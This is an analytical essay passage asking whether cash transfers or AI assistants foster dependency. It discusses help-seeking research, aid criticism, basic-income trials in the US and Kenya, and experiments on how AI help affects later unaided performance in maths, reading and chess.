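Some philosophers deny that a tool is always separate from the person who uses it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They think a process that would count as thinking inside someone's head should also count when part of it happens outside.

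If the trader's assistant is part of her thinking in this way, testing her without it seems unfair, like testing Inga's memory after removing part of her brain. But Clark and Chalmers don't count every useful tool as part of a person's thinking. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the facts down because he had already accepted them, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was essential. The trader's own record of her customers' debts fits this description well, but a new price from the assistant fits it badly because she has never accepted it before.

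The requirement of automatic trust also conflicts with the idea of independence as control. Otto doesn't question his notebook, whereas Ratzka wanted users to give instructions and decide how their helpers work. The more carefully the trader checks the assistant's prices, the less the assistant resembles Otto's notebook, but if she stops checking, she is no longer directing it. Defenders of AI help therefore can't easily use both arguments about the same price.

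The extended-mind argument also implies that losing the help is more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with people's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the people themselves. Shutting down the trader's assistant might then be closer to injuring her than to cancelling a convenience. That is a reason to protect her access, but it also implies that she has become dependent in one sense, because losing the help would badly harm her.

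### Directing a job without the skill to do it

To control her prices, the trader has to be able to tell a good price from a bad one. Suppose the assistant leaves out the 30 cents she pays to transport each litre of oil. She would probably notice in the first month, but perhaps not after three years of accepting its figures. She can still overrule any price, but that gives her little control if she can't tell when to do it. If the help erodes the skills people need to direct it, they can lose control without deciding to give it up.

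This is a serious problem for AI help, but less of one for the help Ratzka had in mind. A man whose assistant runs his bath can still feel whether the water is too hot, and a diner can judge a meal without knowing how to cook it. Judging an answer about pricing draws much more on the knowledge needed to work it out. Cash and Counseling therefore can't show that people would stay in control of help with thinking.

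Defenders can reply that directing help is itself a skill people can learn. Ratzka asked whether a rehabilitation specialist had ever taught anyone in his audience how to delegate, and he wanted experienced users to teach others how to run their own assistance. People also don't have to master every part of the job. Carlson and colleagues report that only a few recipients in Arkansas and Florida took over the payroll and other financial paperwork. In New Jersey, nobody took the exam required to do so, even though the training was free. Recipients could leave the paperwork to someone else and still choose their helpers.

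The trader might also judge the assistant by its results, as a factory owner can judge a machine she doesn't know how to operate. But quick sales can hide a loss. Suppose the trader pays $1.80 a litre for oil and 30 cents a litre for transport, and the assistant recommends selling it at $2.00. At that price the oil sells quickly, and she takes in $200 for 100 litres that cost her $210. To notice the loss, she has to remember all her costs and subtract them from her takings. That requires less knowledge than setting a good price, which also depends on what other stalls charge and what customers will pay. If she can still check the figures this way, or has a sister who can, she can direct the assistant without being able to do its work herself.

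She would still have to do the checking, and people don't always use the control they have. Florida's Cash and Counseling programme expected recipients to contact a counsellor themselves to start their spending plan. At nine months, 48% of those still living in the community had never received the allowance. In Arkansas, where counsellors took more of the initiative, the figure was 12%. Other differences may explain part of the gap, since Floridians in the trial already had services, and some feared losing their case managers.

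## The case that the form of the help matters more than whether it is money or AI

A charity could pay the trader's rent every month for ten years. An AI assistant could ask her which costs she has left out of a price, then wait while she works them out. Here the money takes over more of her effort than the AI does. People who hold the third position would therefore first ask whether help supports a person's effort or replaces it, rather than whether it is money or AI. They can draw on research about how pupils ask for help and on criticism of foreign aid.

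### Asking for a hint and asking for the answer

Early researchers on child development often counted asking for help as a sign of dependence. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, argued that they had overlooked the harm in not asking, since a child may then fail to learn something she could have mastered with a little support. Her distinction between executive and instrumental help is based on what learners want when they ask. Those who seek executive help care more about the result than the method, while those who seek instrumental help want only a hint or an explanation.

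The trader's oil costs her $1.80 a litre, plus 30 cents for transport. If she asks the assistant what to charge and copies the figure, she has sought executive help, and she will have to ask again when her supplier raises his price. If she asks which costs traders tend to forget, she remembers the transport, adds it to the $1.80 and sees that she must charge more than $2.10. Next month she can do the sum again without asking. *Consistently inconsistent* (Wosnitza, Labitzke and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example from school. A pupil who asks for the answer without making much effort can finish the assignment, but she still depends on help when a similar difficulty comes up.

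Nelson-Le Gall also questioned whether persistence is always good. Some children keep working at a problem without success, even though better strategies are available, because stopping would mean admitting failure. A trader who struggles with a sum for ten minutes and then asks for a hint hasn't given up. But an experimenter who counted minutes of solitary effort would wrongly record her as more dependent than a trader who struggled alone for an hour.

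Instrumental help also has a limitation, because people have to know enough to ask for it. Nelson-Le Gall cites a 1976 experiment in which three-year-olds needed a tutor's help with a problem more than older children did, but ignored the tutor most. The trader knows what goes into a price, so she can use a hint about pricing. But she has never written a business plan, and may need to see a finished one before she can ask a sensible question about it.

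There is some evidence that people who seek instrumental help do better. Nelson-Le Gall describes a study of high school students who worked in small groups on a hard mathematics problem. Those who gave or asked for explanations did best on similar problems afterwards. *The Impact of Help-Seeking on Individual Task Performance* (2011) followed 110 newly hired employees who dealt with customers. The link between asking for more help and performance depended on whether the employees had an "autonomous" or a "dependent" approach to asking, a contrast close to Nelson-Le Gall's. Neither study can show that the form of the help caused the difference, since able or keen people may both ask for explanations and do well anyway. The employees' records also measured their performance at work, where they could still ask for help.

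### The jigsaw puzzle trial

Jerry Avorn, a doctor, and Ellen Langer, a psychologist, avoided the first of these problems by randomly assigning people to different kinds of help. In the trial they reported in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), 72 nursing home residents worked on a simple jigsaw puzzle. Helpers physically assisted one group, gave a second only verbal encouragement, and left a third alone. Avorn and Langer then tested the residents without help, measuring how much of the puzzle they completed and how quickly.

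The residents who had received physical help did worse on the later test than those who had received only encouragement or had been left alone. The helped residents had as much company as the encouraged ones, so lack of attention can't explain this.

At least two explanations are possible. When a helper placed a piece, the resident missed a chance to practise. She may also have taken the help as a sign that she couldn't manage, and so tried less hard later. The model of fading skill in the case for the first position includes only missed practice. If the residents also lost confidence, help could do more harm than that model predicts, even over a short period.

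The trial matters for the third position because the helpers were people, who presumably meant well. They used no machine, so whatever made the residents do worse was not unique to AI.

But the trial was small, with about two dozen people in each group, and the task was a puzzle that nobody needed to finish. Residents of an institution may also be quicker than market traders to conclude that they can't do something. The trial supports only part of the third position. It is evidence that human help can weaken later performance when it replaces effort, but no group received money, so it can't show that money ever does the same.

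### Ellerman's case against both directives and gifts

The economist David Ellerman worked at the World Bank for ten years and came to think that most development aid was bad for the people it was meant to help. In *Helping People Help Themselves* (2004), he describes two ways aid can go wrong. Helpers can override people's own efforts by deciding what should happen and using money to get it done. They can also undercut those efforts when they give out of kindness and unintentionally reward people for staying in need.

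A charity would override the trader's efforts if it offered her $1,000 on condition that she opened a bakery. She might open one to get the money, run it half-heartedly and close it as soon as the charity stopped checking. The charity would undercut her efforts if it covered her losses whenever the stall had a bad month, because she would have less reason to watch her prices. Ellerman compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take fewer precautions because someone else will pay for the damage.

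Ellerman's objection to overriding is also an argument for unconditional cash. He made it with a numerical example in an earlier paper, also called *Helping People Help Themselves*, where he asked when aid changes people's choices and when it only gives them the means to act (Ellerman 2001). In his example, adapted here to the trader, a charity wants her to open a second stall, for which she needs a cart that she could otherwise sell for $75.

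| | Cart on condition that she opens the stall | Cart with no conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The stall would earn her $100 | She opens it and gains $100 | She opens it and gains $100 |
| The stall would earn her $50 | She opens it and gains $50 | She sells the cart and gains $75 |

If the stall would earn her $100, the condition is pointless, because she would open it anyway. If the stall would earn her only $50, the condition changes her decision and leaves her $25 worse off than if she could choose freely. Ellerman calls aid non-distortionary if it changes what people can afford but not what they would choose to do with a given amount. An unrestricted gift of cash meets this test because she still decides how to use it.

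But he also explains how an unrestricted gift can weaken effort. Suppose the trader is about to learn bookkeeping only because her losses will otherwise close the stall. If the $1,000 covers those losses, she can put off learning. If she already wanted to learn but couldn't afford the class, the same $1,000 would pay for it instead. A donor often can't tell which situation she is in.

Repeated gifts make this harder. Ellerman (2007), in *Helping self-help*, argues that a donor may begin by supporting projects that people were already pursuing, but that word gets round and people start inventing projects to attract the money. He quotes a 1952 memo by Robert Marjolin, an architect of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. Marjolin thought the aid had been necessary, but he feared that the idea that it would always be available was "destructive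 of willpower". His fear about money is close to Yudkowsky's worry about help so dependable that people stop trying.

Ellerman suggests that donors set time limits, ask recipients to contribute a matching sum, or have them pay for the first stage of a project. These measures show whether people want the project for its own sake, but they can exclude the poorest. The trader would have to save more than eight weeks' profit to match a $500 grant from a charity.

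Ellerman makes the same complaint about advice. He thinks experts who hand out answers leave people passive, and should instead ask questions or introduce people to others who have solved a similar problem. A trader who got a finished business plan from a consultant could object for much the same reasons as one who got it from an AI. Ellerman also cites John Stuart Mill, who approved of help as long as it didn't replace a person's "own labour, skill, and prudence". The assistant that sets the trader's prices fails this test because it replaces her skill, and a promise to cover all her losses fails because she no longer has to be prudent.

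Ellerman supports his case mainly with history and the views of earlier thinkers rather than experiments. He also writes mostly about governments and aid agencies. A ministry can spend years adjusting its plans to attract the next loan, but a trader who receives one payment and can't apply again has nothing to gain by staying poor.

Ellerman criticises both kinds of help, but only an assistant that prices the oil does the trader's work for her. A payment that covers her losses leaves the work undone or badly done, and she can still do it whenever she chooses. So he gives a reason to think that money can reduce effort, but much less reason to think that it erodes skill.

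### Six cases

The table classifies six kinds of help by Nelson-Le Gall's definitions. She was writing about learners, so applying them to money is an extension.

| Help | What the person still does | Classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lump sum for tools | Chooses the tools and works with them | Instrumental | She uses the money to pay someone else to do the work |
| A monthly stipend | All her usual tasks, though she has less need to earn | Unclear | It pays for training, or it replaces her earnings for good |
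| A tutor's hint | Solves the problem | Instrumental | The tutor keeps adding hints until only the answer remains |
| A finished essay | Hands it in | Executive | She studies it as a model and then writes her own |
| An agent that runs a business | Collects the profits and perhaps checks the accounts | Executive | She keeps the main decisions and gives the agent the routine work |
| A navigation app | Drives, and follows the directions | Executive for finding the way, instrumental for getting there | She works out a route first and uses the app to check it |

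Money and AI help each fall into more than one category, as the third position implies. The monthly stipend is the hardest to place because it isn't help with any particular task. The trader still does all the work of running the stall, but the stipend pays her rent for her, so its category depends on which of these counts as the task. Transfer experiments can't settle that, though they can show whether monthly payments reduce work more than lump sums do.

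The navigation app raises the same difficulty. A driver who wants to reach a hospital gets just enough help to drive herself there, but a new taxi driver who wants to learn the city gets the answers she is supposed to be working out. Almost any help looks instrumental if the goal is broad enough. The finished essay helps a student get a degree, and the agent helps its owner feed her family. Someone therefore has to decide what the recipient should be able to do without the help before classifying it.

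### When someone wants only the result

Nelson-Le Gall accepted that some problems call for executive help, but she objected to people continually relying on others for more help than they needed. Ellerman likewise allows for cases such as vaccinating children, where it doesn't matter whether the family learns to do anything as long as the children are vaccinated. He objects that aid agencies treat this as the model for all help, including help meant to change what people can do for themselves.

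By Danaher's test, the trader could leave her letters to the assistant but had reason to keep doing her own pricing. For the business plan, the result depends on what she needs it for. If a lender requires a plan but won't read it, only the document matters. If she wants the plan to help her decide whether to open a second stall, much of the benefit comes from working through the costs, and she loses that if she is just given the finished plan.

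People may also disagree about whose goal counts. A student may want only a finished essay, but her teacher set it so that she would practise writing, and can therefore object to executive help. The trader has no one in the teacher's position. If she says she wants a price and doesn't want to learn how to set one, an outsider who insists on giving her hints is overriding her wishes, which is one of the things Ellerman warns against.

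The two kinds of help-seeking are also hard to measure, because Nelson-Le Gall defined them by what the learner intends. Researchers could see from a log of the trader's conversations that she asked for a complete answer, but not whether she copied the figure or spent the evening working out how the assistant had reached it. Answer offloading is easier to count, but the count includes some people who learn from the solutions they receive.

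The form of AI help is also less fixed than the form of a cash transfer. A donor decides once whether to send a lump sum or a monthly payment, while the trader chooses between a hint and an answer every time she picks up her phone, often with a customer waiting. A helper that supplies whatever she asks for will have little influence on that choice. In the study by Wosnitza and colleagues, half the primary school teachers encouraged pupils working in groups to seek help from other groups or the teacher, and the rest discouraged it, but all said they wouldn't refuse a request.

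If people usually ask AI assistants for answers rather than hints, someone can accept that the form of help matters most and still worry more about AI than about cash. Experiments that compare hints with answers can measure how each affects later unaided work, but not how often people choose each one in ordinary use.

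## Does money reduce effort? What transfer experiments found

If money supports effort, people who receive it should keep working. Economists can test this by giving cash to randomly chosen people and comparing how much they work with how much similar people work without it. In one of the largest and most careful American trials, recipients worked a little less than they otherwise would have. In poorer countries, recipients have on average worked as much as people without the money, or more.

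### A thousand dollars a month

In the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, two charities in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, with no conditions on how they used it. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues compared the two groups' work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026).

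Among people who got $50 a month, 63% had a job by the study's preferred measure, which combines state records with surveys. People who got $1,000 a month were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have one. They also worked one to two hours less a week, and their income, not counting the transfer, was about $1,800 a year lower. Both were drops of roughly 5%. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did, so for each dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less.

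All the estimates show a fall in employment, but its size depends on the data. The fall is 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using state records alone, though the records miss some contract and gig work. The combined estimate has also changed slightly. Vivalt and colleagues reported it as 3.9 points in September 2025.

Recipients worked no less during the trial than before it. In surveys, about 58% of them had jobs at the start. While the payments lasted, about 72% did, compared with 74% of the control group. Pay for low-wage workers was rising quickly at the time, and both groups earned more than before. The payments seem to have made the increase in work slightly smaller.

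Most of the difference came from people having no job, rather than cutting their hours or giving up a second job. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that many low-paid jobs don't let people choose their hours. At the start of the study, 44% of those with jobs would have preferred to work more or less than they did.

The model of fading skill assumed that cash led the trader to cut her effort by 5%, which is close to the average cut in the American trial. But that average combines some people who weren't working with many who carried on as before. In the model, a person who stops completely has only 0.35 of her skill left after ten periods, while those who carry on as before lose nothing. So if the payments eroded anyone's skills, the loss probably fell on a small group. Even for them it may have been brief, because the payments lengthened the average spell without work only from 7.8 months to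 8.6.

### What people did with the time

Participants used a phone app to record everything they did on randomly chosen days. Leisure rose more than any other use of time, but the increase was not statistically significant once Vivalt and colleagues adjusted for the number of activities they compared. They could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement.

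Supporters of cash transfers often hope that people will use the money to hold out for a better job, study or start a business. Vivalt and colleagues asked about 35 aspects of job quality, including pay, training, stability and how bosses treated people, and found no improvement. They could rule out an increase in pay of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the share who started one. The study could not rule out an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, and the estimate grew over the three years. The businesses people started were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in a block of flats. The transfers had no significant effect on education overall, though there were hints of one among people in their twenties.

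Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activity did not make up for the fall in work, but they don't think this makes the programme a failure. They argue that as people get richer, they value extra free time more than extra things to buy, and that recipients showed by their choices that time off "is something they prize highly". In this view, the main benefit of such a programme is giving people more choice about how to spend their time and money, even if few use it for any one purpose.

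I find it hard to call this dependency

 in any sense except less effort: recipients worked slightly less, but they had more to decide for themselves. One finding does count against the argument from choice. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second the difference had mostly gone.

### Small pilots and large ones

Many American cities have run their own trials, and supporters often cite results that look better than OpenResearch's. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid out about $481 million. Only 30 assigned people at random and published results on employment. The payments in those 30 raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points.

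The larger pilots deserve more weight because small ones are imprecise. Suppose a pilot compares 151 recipients with 175 other people, the median sizes among the 30 pilots, and about half of each group would have jobs without the money. The margin of error is then about 11 points either way. If the payments lowered employment by 4 points, a pilot of that size would still show an increase nearly a quarter of the time. The actual results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20. Because they varied so much, the average of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is compatible with a small fall.

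Pilots also lost track of many participants, an average of 37% where the rate could be calculated. This can bias the results if, for example, recipients who found work were more likely to keep answering surveys than non-recipients who found work. Even the biggest pilot, in Los Angeles, with 3,202 recipients, lost 55% of its original sample. By contrast, OpenResearch reached 96% of participants for its last main survey.

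Still, OpenResearch's study is one of the four large pilots, so the four don't independently support its result. Vivalt and colleagues also point out that two large trials had no significant effect on employment, a pilot in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and Baby's First Years, which paid low-income mothers $333 a month for more than six years. All the pilots overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, when many families were getting other government help. Corinth and Mayhew, who work at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, therefore advise caution in using any of them to predict the effects of a permanent national programme.

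### Lottery winners and permanent payments

Lotteries let researchers test whether people work less after receiving more money than a charity is likely to give them. Golosov and colleagues (2024) studied winners in the United States. Corinth and Mayhew report that these winners earned 52 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income.

This estimate applies to a prize's yearly value, not the full amount. Economists calculate that value by assuming that the winner spends the prize gradually. Someone whose prize is worth $20,000 a year would therefore earn about $10,400 a year less. The comparison with OpenResearch's 28 cents depends on this assumption. According to Vivalt and colleagues, the same theory implies that OpenResearch's recipients should have saved about 90% of their payments, whereas they seem to have spent nearly all of the money as it came.

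Richer lottery winners cut their work more than poorer ones. OpenResearch found a similar pattern: income fell more among people who started above the poverty line. Lottery players also tend to have higher incomes and like risk more than the people a basic income would target. These results partly support Yudkowsky's worry about the children of rich parents, since large sums do seem to reduce work. But they measure earnings, and a winner who leaves a dull job may try hard at something else.

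Payments that people expect to continue for life don't always reduce work. Alaska pays every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth, which came to $1,606 in 2019. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found these payments had almost no effect on work and another that found modest reductions. They also cite research that found no effect on parents' employment among the Eastern Cherokee, who receive a share of casino profits.

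### Cash in poorer countries

There is much more evidence from poorer countries. The statistical review *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. It included only randomised trials and left out programmes that added substantial training or coaching, so the results mostly reflect the money itself.

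Crosta and colleagues tested "dependency" theories, which they define as theories that transfers discourage work and so lower people's incomes. They conclude that these theories are wrong. Compared with the control group, a transfer of the median size raised the share of people working by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.2. Monthly income rose by $1.40 for every $100 people had received in total, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

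The income result doesn't settle whether cash reduces effort, because a trader who buys a freezer can earn more while working less. The results for work itself matter more, but they are weaker. The estimate for the share of people working relies on only 17 results, and two unusually large ones from a single Nigerian programme account for part of it. For hours worked, the estimate was an extra 0.3 hours a week, with an interval from 0.3 fewer to 0.9 more. This is good evidence against a large fall in work, but weaker evidence that cash makes people work harder.

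People also moved from paid jobs into self-employment, mostly outside farming. A survey that counted only wages would have recorded this as a loss of work.

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report on a trial in rural Kenya that tests the fear that people stop trying once they can count on help. GiveDirectly, the charity behind the Rwandan chatbot, paid every adult in the chosen villages. (Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of the charity.) The researchers assigned 295 villages at random to four groups:

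- in 44 villages, each adult gets about $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for twelve years
- in 80 villages, each adult got the same payments for two years
- in 71 villages, each adult got about $500 at the start, in two instalments
- in 100 villages, nobody got anything.

The main survey took place after nearly two years, when adults in the first three groups had received about the same amount, but only those in the twelve-year group expected much more.

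None of the three kinds of payment changed how much households worked in total. In the twelve-year villages, people did fewer hours of paid farm work and slightly more in their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their profits nearly doubled, without deducting the value of the family's own labour. Marjolin had feared that aid people could always count on would destroy their willpower. After two years, the amount people worked showed no sign of this, although those in the twelve-year group reported feeling less in control of their lives.

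Because everyone in a village received a transfer, the trial can't show how much of the growth came from a shopkeeper's own transfer and how much from customers with more to spend. A trader who was the only person in her town to receive $1,000 would not benefit from customers having more to spend.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when Covid-19 arrived during the lean farming season. The transfers still modestly reduced hunger and depression. The lost income is evidence that the new businesses were vulnerable to a crisis, not that recipients had become less capable of running them.

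### Lump sums and regular payments

Ellerman's criticism of repeated gifts suggests that regular payments should weaken effort more than a single payment. Neither the review nor the Kenyan trial found that they did, but the way people received money affected how they used it.

The table shows the main comparison in the review by Crosta and colleagues, with 95% intervals in brackets. To compare spending fairly, they divided each total by the number of months since the first payment, so a lump sum of $1,200 paid twenty months earlier counts as $60 a month.

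| How people received the money | Extra monthly spending per $100 a month | Extra assets per $100 received in total |
|---|---|---|
| Regular payments, still arriving | $83.70 (65.80 to 102.70) | $1.60 (−15.50 to 18.70) |
| Regular payments, now finished | $56.60 (31.60 to 82.40) | $26.00 (12.20 to 39.90) |
| Lump sum | $42.00 (27.40 to 57.30) | $21.70 (12.80 to 30.90) |

People spent most of the money from regular payments while the payments continued. But those whose payments had ended held about as many extra assets as those given a lump sum, so regular payments evidently didn't stop people from saving or investing. There were too few studies to show whether the timing of payments affected hours worked.

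In Kenya, the lump sum and the twelve-year payments had similar effects on business, while the two-year payments had smaller effects. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which some households know of a good business opportunity but can't borrow to pay for it. In one simulation, the business costs $2,900 to start, and the shorter programme pays a household $3,000 in total. A household that receives a lump sum can start at once. A household that will be paid for many years has reason to save up, because it will have more money to put into the business later. A household on the shorter programme would have saved enough only when the payments were about to end, so it doesn't save for the business. If the business costs $1,450 instead, all three households start it immediately.

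The model is only one possible explanation, but people's saving habits fit it. Those in the twelve-year group paid much more into savings clubs, whose members contribute regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. This turned small payments into the larger sums they needed. It is some of the best evidence in the Kenyan trial for the argument that money leaves people to act, because nobody told recipients what to save for and they had to organise the saving themselves.

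### Why the results differ

The income effect should lead both the market trader and a warehouse worker in Dallas to work less. But unlike the warehouse worker, whose hourly wage stays the same, the trader can invest in her stall and earn more per hour, which gives her a new reason to work.

The trials broadly fit this account. In Kenya, where only 13% of households had a bank account and people borrowed very little, cash led to more businesses. In the American trial, it had no clear effect on business starts or wages. Vivalt and colleagues also found no significant reduction in the obstacles to work that people reported, though some advocates hope cash will help Americans work by paying for childcare or transport.

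The income effect may be present in Kenya too, but hidden by the gains from new businesses. Poverty alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the review by Crosta and colleagues found hardly any difference in effects between poorer and better-off countries. The pattern may depend on whether people can put money into their own work, which is easier for a stall owner than for an employee. None of the trials can separate this from the many other differences between rural Kenya and Dallas.

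### Skill, persistence and life after the payments

None of these trials tested how well people could do a particular task. Wages are a poor substitute for such a test because they depend on employers as well as skill, and researchers can't observe a wage for someone who isn't working. If the trader received $1,000 and became worse at pricing, a survey of her hours and profits might not show it, especially if a new freezer brought in more customers.

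The trials also didn't measure persistence on a hard problem. The closest measure in the OpenResearch study may be job hunting. Recipients were more likely than the control group to have applied for a job recently, but over three months they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs than the control group's average of 5.5. The difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes, and it could mean that recipients gave up sooner or were choosier.

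There is also a little evidence about what happens when payments stop. In their final year of payments, OpenResearch's recipients did more to look for work, perhaps to prepare for the payments ending. Afterward, the gap in employment and earnings between recipients and the control group was smaller and no longer statistically significant, although the estimates were still fairly large. In the review of poorer countries, households whose payments had ended were still spending more than the control group, so losing the money had not left them worse off than if they had never received it.

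But few of the studies in that review followed people for more than four years. The main survey in Kenya came just before the two-year payments ended, and the twelve-year payments will not end until 2030.

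## Does AI help weaken later unaided work? What short experiments found

Researchers who study AI assistants measure unaided performance, which the cash trials did not. They let some people practise a task with an assistant, then take the assistant away and give everyone the same test. Most of these experiments are short, and they use school arithmetic, reading passages and puzzles rather than the work people do for a living.

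### Fractions with the assistant, then without it

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report three experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, participants worked through fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Some were randomly given a GPT-5 chat assistant in a sidebar. It already had the text of the problem, so they could get a solution just by asking. After eleven or twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant, and everyone had three more to solve. The instructions had mentioned that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not when.

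In the first experiment, with 305 people, those who had practised with the assistant solved on average 1.7 of the three final problems (57%), compared with 2.2 (74%) for those who had worked alone. The assistant group also skipped more problems.

Only the AI group lost anything before the test in this experiment, so its members might have done worse because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool or thrown by the change of screen. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore gave the control group a side panel of worked examples, which also disappeared before the test. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or about a fifth of a problem, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. This control is still imperfect, because a panel of examples is a smaller loss than an assistant that does the work.

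The third experiment used practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants read pairs of short texts and answered a multiple-choice question about each pair. One group had the assistant for the first five questions, while the control group worked alone, and both groups answered the last three without it. On those three, the assistant group got 76% right, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The difference in skipping can explain at most seven points of the thirteen-point gap in correct answers, so the assistant group probably also did worse on the questions they attempted.

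Participants knew that their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so anyone who skipped a question lost nothing and finished sooner. The trader, by contrast, has nothing to tell the customer if she gives up on a price. People may therefore give up less often at work than the skip rates suggest.

The lower scores are also hard to interpret as deskilling, because adults who learned fractions at school can't have forgotten them in ten minutes. More probably, the control group refreshed a rusty method by using it a dozen times, while people who had the assistant didn't relearn it and perhaps also made less effort. One of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem, so anyone who had already worked it out had a head start.

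Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might try less. An assistant that finishes in seconds may change their sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slower and harder. And people who haven't struggled through problems by themselves may not learn what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments were not designed to test them.

### A similar experiment with no clear loss

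Maier and colleagues ran their own fractions experiment in August 2026, randomly assigning 704 people in Britain to five groups. One group practised ten problems with an assistant and then attempted six alone. Another did the same without an assistant. The group with the assistant solved 62% of the test problems and the group without it solved 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

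This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points worse with the assistant to 5 points better. That range includes the 6-point gap in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, but not the 17-point gap in their first. Maier and colleagues recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 points, but only about an even chance of detecting a gap of 6.

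So the two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both results are compatible with a loss of a few percentage points.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss in the second team's experiment. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for it. Fewer than 40% ever did, and nearly a third never used the assistant. Maier and colleagues think having to ask for the answer put people off. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants reported using the assistant mainly to get answers.

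But the experiments differed in other ways too. Maier and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would take a test without the assistant, which gave them a reason to practise. They showed everyone the correct solution after each practice problem, so someone who had copied an answer saw it again. They also used new numbers in the test, so nobody could benefit from remembering a particular problem. They did not test an assistant that volunteered full answers, so their experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

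### Hints and full answers

In both teams' data, people who asked for answers did worse later. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, those who asked the assistant directly for answers had the lowest test scores and scored lower than they had on a pretest. Maier and colleagues found that people's odds of solving a test problem were 32% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of practice problems on which they requested the full answer.

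These people chose to ask for answers, though, rather than being assigned to. Maier and colleagues adjusted for confidence, since less confident people asked for more answers and did worse on the test, but people may have differed in other ways. The pretest accounts for differences in initial ability but not boredom. Someone who had lost interest by the fifth problem might ask for the answers to the rest and then skip the test.

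A field experiment in high schools avoids this difficulty. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, pupils who used a guarded version that gave hints and guiding questions, and a control group that used neither. Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot did better during practice but worse than the control group on a later exam without it. Most of their conversations included at least one request for a solution. Pupils with the guarded version scored the same as the control group on the exam, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

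Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot wrongly thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done. This casts doubt on the view that people can be trusted to direct their own help. The trader may be happy with her assistant and still be wrong about how it affects her pricing.

Bastani also worked on a longer trial with Stefanos Poulidis and Osbert Bastani, reported in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). More than 200 chess club members trained for three months against a computer opponent set to their level. Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview* that the software alerted both groups to critical positions where there was a best move to find. One group could also ask for more help at any time, including having the best move revealed. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's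 magazine, players who could ask for help improved by 30%, and those who got only the automatic alerts improved by 64%.

Since both groups had tips from a machine, the trial can't show whether either learned more or less than people with no AI at all. It does show the effect of adding answers on request to otherwise identical help. Both groups got better at chess, but the group that could request answers improved less.

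Players used the help sparingly at first, but by the end of three months they were having a move revealed every three or four moves. Strong players did this as well as weak ones. Some told interviewers they knew it was bad for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. If people generally use help more over time, the restraint that Maier and colleagues saw in a single session may be a poor guide to what the same people would do after a few months.

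People can sometimes learn from finished answers. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them high-quality examples. They put in less effort than people who practised in other ways, but later wrote better letters unaided, even compared with people who had received personal feedback from human editors. People can learn to write cover letters by reading good ones, but the answer to a fraction problem gives them less to imitate, and being shown a chess move doesn't explain why to play it.

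So full answers seem to do harm when they replace practice and leave little to learn from. Avorn and Langer's nursing-home trial, in which human helpers put in the jigsaw pieces, fits this pattern. The trader may learn from a finished business plan if she reads it closely, as with the cover letter, but a bare price may give her as little to learn from as the chess move did.

### Learning to program

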